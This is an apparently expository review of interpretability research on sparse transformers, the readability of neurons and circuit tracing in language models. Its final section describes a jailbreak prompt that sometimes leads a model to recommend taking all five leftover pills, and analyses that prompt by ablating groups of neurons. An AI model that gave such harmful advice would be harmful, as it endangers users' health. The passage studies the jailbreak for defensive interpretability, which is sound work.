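In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models with few connections, so that they wouldn't have to separate a dense network into parts afterward. The models were GPT-2-style transformers trained on Python code. After every training update, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

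A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels, Gao and colleagues' term for the dimensions of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up scarce weights, so training favours keeping it in one place.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Switching a node off mean-ablates it, using averages over the training data. They then trained the switches to minimise

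$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\times(\text{number of nodes left on})$$

and adjusted the number of nodes until the task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights between its nodes.

The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code about equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes from a sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a weaker test than replacing nodes with values from other inputs, which was much harder for their circuits to pass. Their circuits also haven't been tested with VPD's search for damaging combinations.

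### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, either `("` or `('`. The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotes and is positive for both tokens. Another classifies them and is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the classifier's value to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises that of `')`.

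The table works through `print("hi` with invented numbers:

| Token | Attention score from detector | Value from classifier | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| `("` | 4 | +1 | 0.96 |
| `hi` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The head writes $0.96\times1=0.96$, and the model closes the string with a double quote. If the string had opened with `('`, the value would be −1, the head would write −0.96, and the model would close the string with a single quote.

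Gao and colleagues tested whether they could treat the query as constant. Holding it constant across all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the small variations in the query matter little. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in this circuit. With so few connections, someone might find the circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task. But some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

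A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket, a nested list has an average of $2/10=0.2$ after ten tokens and a flat list has $1/10=0.1$, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.05, below the threshold. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment also caused the sparse model to close a flat list with two brackets.

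These are among the most detailed explanations of any circuit in a language model, but the researchers chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. The bracket circuit is also more complicated than its description. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts omitted from the description have another 1,217.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this comes from the hardware, because GPUs multiply matrices in solid blocks and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplication units, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they don't think these models can ever be as efficient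 as dense ones.

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. The researchers haven't yet been able to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### From the sparse model to an ordinary one

Leading chatbots will not run on sparse weights, so the value of these circuits depends on whether dense models work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues think that both may learn the same basic patterns. They found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random weights. This is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. The shared failure on long lists is stronger evidence, because the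 researchers predicted it from the sparse circuit. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, also resembles a known design, in which an induction head relies on a previous-token head. One head copies the variable's name to the position of its value, and a later head uses the name to find that position.

The researchers also tried to connect sparse and dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer that convert the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and back. They also ran hybrids during training that start in one model and finish in the other, and optimized the hybrids' outputs to match the dense model's.

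An experimenter can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one. Changing the channel for quote type from double to single steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote. Another test changed a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which needs a new line. The dense model became more likely to output a colon, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers. The results show that the bridge finds a direction that affects the right behaviour, but this could happen even if the dense model calculates the answer with a different circuit.

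For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest either building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which patterns to look for, or bridging a leading model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. They accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) then tested whether a single weight can be explained on its own. The study covered one of OpenAI's sparse models, the dense model Pythia-70M, and a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its tests, far more than in the dense ones. Training for sparsity therefore seems to make even single weights readable, but researchers can't expect to read ordinary models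 in the same way.

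## The return to neurons, 2025 to 2026

Weight-sparse training produces readable neurons but takes a lot of compute. From November 2025, several groups argued that the neurons of ordinary models are already readable enough to work with. They said earlier researchers had given up on neurons because they measured the wrong quantities or used weak tools. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B support this view, but addition is an unusually orderly task.

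### About 200 neurons for a verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce traced how Llama-3.1-8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They used 300 pairs of sentences per template to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. The score was the logit difference between the two verb forms.

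Marks and colleagues had found in a much smaller model that circuits for this task need far fewer SAE features than neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that such comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, using the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which mix the contributions of all the layer's neurons. A single active neuron can change thousands of coordinates, so a circuit built from coordinates needs many of them to capture one neuron's effect. When they used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

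Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features when the researchers ranked both with integrated gradients, the averaging method behind EAP-IG. They closed the gap with a different way of scoring, called RelP, which makes one backward pass through a copy of the network that is linear for the current input. In this copy, the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the sigmoid inside each gated neuron keep the values they had on that input. The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is

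$$(v_{\text{original}}-v_{\text{counterfactual}})\;\frac{\partial m_{\text{linear}}}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and the counterfactual is the sentence with the other subject.

RelP needs one more rule for the multiplication inside a gated neuron. Suppose the gate reading is 3, its sigmoid is 0.95 and the value reading is 2, so the activation is $3\times0.95\times2=5.7$. An ordinary gradient would credit each reading with the whole 5.7, for a total of 11.4. RelP halves both credits to 2.85, so they add up to the activation.

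With this scoring, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough to keep almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the researchers set every other MLP neuron to its average activation in the original model. When they set the 200 neurons to their averages instead, the preference almost disappeared. SAE features gave circuits of about the same size and quality, but they require a trained SAE, and the SAE circuits could also include error nodes. RelP was also the best attribution method the researchers tested on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

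RelP can be used on ordinary text, without matched pairs of sentences, because the results were similar when the researchers replaced the counterfactual activation with zero. They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state a city is in. Changing these neurons' activations changed the answer.

The circuit for verbs leaves the attention heads running normally, so it doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb. Removing all 200 neurons at once is only one of the many removals that Wang and colleagues' completeness test calls for. A small circuit also isn't necessarily easy to interpret, because each of the 200 neurons could do something quite different in other sentences.

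### The cat-and-car neuron again

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, took up that problem in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that most neurons in modern models have one main job, but calls the essay informal and its argument a working hypothesis. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, and he begins by taking back two of its best-known examples.

The first is 4e:55, the InceptionV1 neuron that he and his co-authors had called a mixture of cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also fires on V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's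 face or a snail's shell.

The flames and pool tables are the best evidence for the new reading. It is easy to find a shape that two things share after seeing both, but a pool table has little to do with cats or cars. The new reading doesn't fit perfectly, because a V shape doesn't obviously explain the cats' legs in Olah and colleagues' original evidence.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. On this account, "V shape" alone is incomplete because it omits which V-shaped things the neuron responds to most.

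The second is the original example of superposition, in which Olah and colleagues thought the network stored a car signal across several dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published one.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100% of them are in the retrained network.

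This experiment challenges superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1. If the last layer was tangled because the network had too few neurons, changing the architecture without adding neurons shouldn't have untangled it. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, where the larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. The small versions didn't mix unrelated things, unlike the toy models of superposition, which did when they had more features than dimensions. "Easy to interpret" is Cammarata's own judgement, but readers can check it by browsing the retrained network.

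Even if every neuron had a single function, a transformer could still have superposition in its residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep all the neurons' output directions separate. Researchers could study these neurons without first separating the signals in the residual stream, but the signals would still interfere with each other.

### How a neuron grows offshoots

Some neurons respond to several things, and Cammarata explains most of these cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These triggers would look unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron. Cammarata and his colleagues first suggested this explanation in 2021, when they couldn't yet watch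 neurons develop. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find, and he reports that they also grew into neighbouring concepts.

Other neurons seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs only because the observer has missed what the inputs share. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay, thezvi quotes the case of a neuron in a leading language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them, and the translated Bengali fitted the pattern too.

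Recursive generalization and superposition can produce neurons that look alike in a list of examples, so a list isn't enough to tell them apart. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated things together only because they rarely occur at the same time. Many pairings would then be almost equally good, and retraining the network from other random weights should produce different ones. Under recursive generalization, neurons grow from one concept to a neighbouring one, so the pairings should make sense after each retraining, and the offshoots should appear later in training than the main response. Cammarata's observations of growing neurons support recursive generalization, but he chose which neurons to study.

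The explanation also matters less to someone reading a circuit than to someone asking how networks learn. A connection from the "iy" neuron is still ambiguous, because the diagram doesn't show whether the neuron fired on the letters or on "do it yourself".

### Why 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor, related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated interpretability project that he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

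The two figures differ in almost every respect, and a third figure, which Hindustan Times reports, helps to separate some of the differences.

| Year | Model | Unit | Criterion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron, random sample of 500 | One main meaning | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | One main job | about 90% |

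Counting poles instead of neurons is enough to raise the score. Suppose a neuron's activation is positive on Korean text and negative on web addresses. The neuron fails the test because it has two unrelated meanings, but its positive and negative poles both pass when scored separately because each has one meaning. Counting poles is reasonable for gated neurons, whose two signs have opposite effects, but it is an easier test than counting neurons.

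The GPT-2 XL figure rose from 1.7% to 70% between 2023 and 2026, but both the tools and the criterion changed in that time. AI agents can now run many experiments on one neuron, which may reveal meanings that the 2023 project missed. A neuron can also have one main meaning without being interpretable by the 2023 measure. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from each change. The model was the same both times, and the margin of error for 500 neurons, about four percentage points, is too small to explain the increase. thezvi, who thinks the work is solid but in some ways overstated, also objects to reading the figures as a like-for-like improvement.

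In a footnote, Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on thresholds, especially on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the *Titanic* and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and the technology of the period, so counting the weak activations adds related meanings. His tool also wrongly reported unrelated functions for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

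In the sets he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations, but these samples are small. Rechecking apparent failures can only raise the score. The neurons that passed need equally close inspection, because some may have second meanings that the tool overlooked.

### Four tests in one model

On 10 November, Goodfire published a companion paper with more systematic measurements, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. This model also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

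They first tested how many activations the model needs. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For example, if the loss were 2.0 to begin with, this increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

It is less clear how much ability the model lost. In the small language model that Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey decomposed, a 4.8% rise in loss was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training compute. That conversion needn't hold for Qwen, but it shows that a small percentage rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training compute. The test is also lenient because it removes the weakest activations. These add little to the residual stream whatever the neuron means, so removing them does less damage than removing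 the same number at random. The result is good evidence that the important activity is sparse, but a neuron could still fire rarely and strongly on several unrelated things.

In the second test, Tigges and colleagues looked for such neurons by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron, and which later neurons use its output, in different contexts. They grouped similar patterns into modes. If a neuron fires on two kinds of text but has the same causes and effects in both, it has one mode. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for "tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

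This is a better way to define a neuron's function than comparing the topics of the texts that activate it, because it measures how the network uses the neuron. The number of modes still depends on how similar two patterns must be to count as one, and on how much causal weight a second mode needs to count as important.

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison with random text made the task easy. Random passages rarely mention Colorado, so the judge could do well by recognising the topic. It would also do well if the description left out the tornadoes, because they are rare. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder comparison, since the judge would have to predict exactly where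 the neuron stops firing.

In the fourth, more demanding test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with the simulated ones. For strong activations, the simulation recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, of which 0.008 is restorable. Recovering 73% of that would lower the loss by about 0.006, or 58% of the total increase. To do this, a description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as when, so this result is much better evidence than the 95%.

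The agents could also use descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions must contain some information about what drives each neuron. But the strongest activations can be unrepresentative, as Bau and colleagues found in an image generator.

All these results are best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They found that the model depends more on these activations and that descriptions predict them better. A description can therefore be accurate and useful while covering only about 6% of a neuron's activations.

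### What a neuron writes

Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output, whereas most earlier descriptions were based on what makes them fire.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in another about the apostle John as author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an existing automated description of its activity doesn't mention this shared output. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output direction, which a description of the positive pole would miss.

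Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate output directions into words. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each number later in a network changes when a number at an earlier layer changes slightly. These slopes vary with the text, so the J-lens averages the Jacobians over many positions to get a single linear map for each layer. Applying the map to a neuron's output direction gives the words that the direction tends to promote. Multiplying the direction by the unembedding matrix would also give a list of words, but it would ignore what later layers do with the signal.

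The averaging can also hide effects, since a direction with a slope of 3 in one context and −3 in another would seem to have none. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add that some positions have very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Their refinement, the J++ lens, fits a separate Jacobian to each group of similar activations and mostly learns to discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning better than the J-lens did.

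Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three objections to studying neurons. The first is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can meet this standard without having a single meaning, as the "John" neuron does even though it fires on hackers and apostles. The standard may be more useful for tracing a circuit, since later layers receive only what the neuron writes, but it doesn't explain why the neuron fired.

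The second objection is that models represent the same concept differently at different layers, so a description from one layer would be useless at another. The researchers tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning at most of them. This would make it easier to connect neurons in different layers, because a direction could be interpreted the same way in both.

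The third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model seems to recall a fact by several interpretable routes at once, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for "Austin". A person can therefore understand how the model recalls a fact without being able to delete it by changing one neuron.

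### Using neurons without training anything

Readable neurons would be more valuable if they helped with practical problems. SAEs had disappointed on practical tests. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from fully decomposing models and towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

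In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran similar tests on neurons. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the texts that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output directions to the residual stream steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

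Neurons therefore don't replace a trained classifier where labels exist, but they come with the model and need no labels or extra training. This also makes it easy to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, neuron by neuron. Such comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The researchers also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

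Other researchers can now try the same approach on a large scale. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced the release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models on 9 November.

### How loosely can "one job" be defined?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He first objects that the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

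The objection matters because an inventive enough person can find a description that covers almost any set of inputs. thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for the righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. If the neuron's activity really follows this description, it is impressively precise. But someone could also have come up with the description by searching for a story that joins a mixed set of texts about shopping and pride. We can't tell which happened from the examples alone.

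A description found afterwards can still be tested by what it predicts. If "V shape" is right, 4e:55 should fire on V-shaped things that nobody considered when choosing the description, and it should not fire on cats photographed from an angle that hides the V. The simulation and text-writing tests by Tigges and colleagues check predictions in this way, so the loose definition is a weaker objection to their results than to Cammarata's 90%. The objection still applies to the count of modes.

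Nanda's second objection, as Hindustan Times summarises it, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might help to carry out a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even with accurate descriptions of both neurons, researchers wouldn't know what a later neuron does when it receives both inputs together, and there are far too many possible combinations to check.

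The unexplained remainder could also matter. If 2 to 4% of poles have no explanation, a model with a million neurons has 40,000 to 80,000 such poles, not counting the weak activations. Cammarata might reply that every neuron researchers explain narrows the possible explanations of its neighbours, which is why he thinks a whole network may be easier to understand than a part of it. So far, though, the published tests mostly measure how well people understand single neurons. They don't test whether the descriptions of those neurons together predict how the model behaves in a new situation.

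### More neurons for each token

The companion paper's sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted to the forum LessWrong on 28 November, studied 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The researchers reversed Goodfire's test by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep.

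In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
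| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study measured only how many neurons a model needs, so its results don't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable. But in practice, a "clean" explanation of a single token in the largest Gemma model would involve 286,000 neurons, even if every one had a perfect label.

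The Transluce circuit is more than 1,000 times smaller than inneratom-ai's because it covers a much narrower task. Its 200 neurons account only for a model's preference for one verb form over another, and the neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, which preserve whatever all the sentences have in common. inneratom-ai set the neurons outside its circuit to zero and required the model to predict every token of ordinary text almost as well as before.

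Some of the increase may come from the way the study sets its limit, which is 2.9% of each model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is stricter and they need more neurons to meet it. For example, the limit would be 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2.0. This is unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase, but it could explain part of the much smaller increase in Granite.

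inneratom-ai also questioned Goodfire's figure for its own model. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they left the shared expert untouched. Once the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. A shared expert with 512 neurons would give exactly this result, since $(320+512)/(4096+512)=18\%$. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together instead of keeping a fixed number in each layer, 12% were enough. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the original figure suggests.

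The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. In mixture-of-experts models, an expert neuron's strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens, but the expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two such models with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. Goodfire's model might behave differently because its router's choices depend much less on which token it is sorting, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet repeated the check there.

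## From single circuits to a whole model

Researchers have explained the circuits that particular models use to find an indirect object, add two numbers and place a square above a circle. A longer list of such explanations would not automatically explain a whole model, because someone would still have to work out what the circuits do together. Accurately labeling every neuron in a language model would leave a similar problem.

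### What a list of circuits leaves out

A whole-model explanation has to cover nearly everything the model does. An explanation that accounts for 99% of the tokens a model writes still leaves about ten unexplained in a 1,000-token reply, and if these fall at random, only one reply in 23,000 has none. Chris Olah has suggested that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Training directly for coverage is also difficult. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise their transcoder's replacement score, which measures how much of a graph's influence avoids the error nodes, but the results were unstable and noisy.

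The explanation also needs connections that hold across inputs, whereas an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

Explaining a whole model also requires rules for how circuits combine. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people switch off the default "can't answer" features. Someone could understand both the refusal circuit and the circuit for recalling an athlete's sport, and still not know which would determine the answer for a name the model had seen only a few times.

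Finally, the explanation needs a test that could show it is incomplete. Checking that a circuit reproduces the model's output is too weak a test, because several different circuits can pass it, and one that passes may fail when the omitted parts are partly switched back on. A stricter test would use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour on new kinds of input, including inputs chosen to make the predictions fail.

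These requirements don't determine which parts an explanation should use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that this choice isn't purely empirical, since unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation can guide the experiments. An explanation in terms of neurons and one in terms of weight components might both predict a model's behavior well but be useful for different purposes.

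### Weights that hold across inputs

Transcoders provide one kind of connection between features that doesn't change with the prompt. This is the direct weight $w_{i\to j}=d_i\cdot e_j$, the dot product of feature $i$'s decoder vector and a later feature $j$'s encoder vector. For a cross-layer feature $i$, the weight is the sum of these products over all the layers it writes to before $j$. In principle, calculating the weight for every pair of features would give a wiring diagram of the whole model.

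Such a diagram would be enormous. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer model had 10 million features. Signals run only from earlier layers to later ones, so each pair counts once, which gives about

$$\frac{10^7\times10^7}{2}=5\times10^{13}$$

pairs. At two bytes per weight, the table would take up 100 terabytes.

Most of the entries would also be meaningless. Because feature directions overlap, even unrelated features have a nonzero weight between them. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$. About one random pair in 3.5 million has a positive overlap more than five times that size, which comes to about 14 million of the $5\times10^{13}$ pairs. Real features aren't random, but the calculation shows how many large weights could arise by chance.

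Ameisen and colleagues call this problem interference. A large weight between two features has no effect if the features are never active together. To filter out such weights, they multiply each one by a co-activation statistic, which measures how active the source $s$ tends to be when the target $t$ is active:

$$w^{\text{filtered}}_{s\to t}=w_{s\to t}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

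Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations, and the averages cover a large sample of text. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a "say Austin" feature.

| Source feature | Raw weight | Co-activation | Filtered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean honorifics | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| "Texas" | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| "capital" | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

The Korean feature has the largest raw weight but almost disappears after filtering.

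This filter deletes the strongest kind of inhibition. If a source always switches its target off completely, as a familiar name might do to "can't answer", the two are never active together and the filtered weight is zero. The filtered weights also depend on the sample of text. Two features that were never active together in the sample might be in an unusual prompt, and the deleted weight would then matter.

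Direct weights also leave out attention, which changes with the prompt. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention when they compute graphs, and they list attributing it to features as an important next step.

### The cost of adding up local graphs

Another approach is to trace many local graphs and combine them. Mazur and colleagues needed about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU to trace one image feature at one position and one denoising step in FLUX.1[schnell]. Tracing that feature everywhere in a single picture, at 1,024 positions and four steps, would take

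$$1{,}024\times4\times40\text{ minutes}=163{,}840\text{ minutes}\approx114\text{ days}$$

Skipping positions where the graphs are nearly identical could greatly reduce the computing time, but that time would still cover only one feature in one picture. Mazur and colleagues' 16 image transcoders have 786,432 features in total. Tracing each feature once would take one GPU about 60 years, or 1,000 GPUs about three weeks.

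A large company could afford that, but nobody could read the result. At the median size of 16,297 edges per pruned graph, the collection would contain almost 13 billion edges. Averaging the graphs could hide contributions that are positive on some prompts and negative on others, as it can with the J-lens. Anyone summarizing the graphs would have to understand the circuits well enough to explain when the sign changes.

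### Automatic descriptions of circuits

Language models might take over the job of reading the graphs. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and labelling of neurons in circuits, which researchers had previously done by hand. They tested the system mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

People usually label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most and the words its output directly promotes. Arora and colleagues found that this can miss influences from further away. In a sample of neurons from every layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. For every prompt, ADAG therefore measures how much each token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to the logits of the most likely next tokens.

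ADAG groups neurons that are similar on both lists. If two neurons have an input similarity of $a$ and an output similarity of $b$, their combined similarity is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

with negative values set to zero. Neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 score only 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that push the answer in opposite directions score zero. On prompts about state capitals with 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means. But the groups weren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how distinct groups are, was only 0.19. The researchers also still choose the number of groups by hand.

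One language model then writes descriptions of each group, and another uses them to predict the original numbers. For groups that people had already identified in the Dallas circuit, a human expert's descriptions of the inputs scored about the same as a language model's, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For effects on the output, the language model's descriptions scored higher, at 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison is biased towards the language model because the researchers used the same score to choose the best of its 20 attempts.

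In a full run of the pipeline on the Dallas prompt, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Most of the 64 groups had little effect when switched off alone.

The harder test used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. The researchers switched groups off or doubled their activations, generated 50 replies each time, and had a language model judge whether the advice was harmful. Without intervention, 28% of replies were harmful.

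| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful when switched off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups strongly affect the jailbreak, although switching off the first also made 21% of the replies incoherent. The last two labels are misleading. Harmful advice disappeared when "medication safety deflection" was switched off and doubled when "unsafe pill advice framing" was switched off. The labels suggest the opposite results. One possible reason is that ADAG describes effects on the first token of the reply, whereas the advice develops over many tokens.

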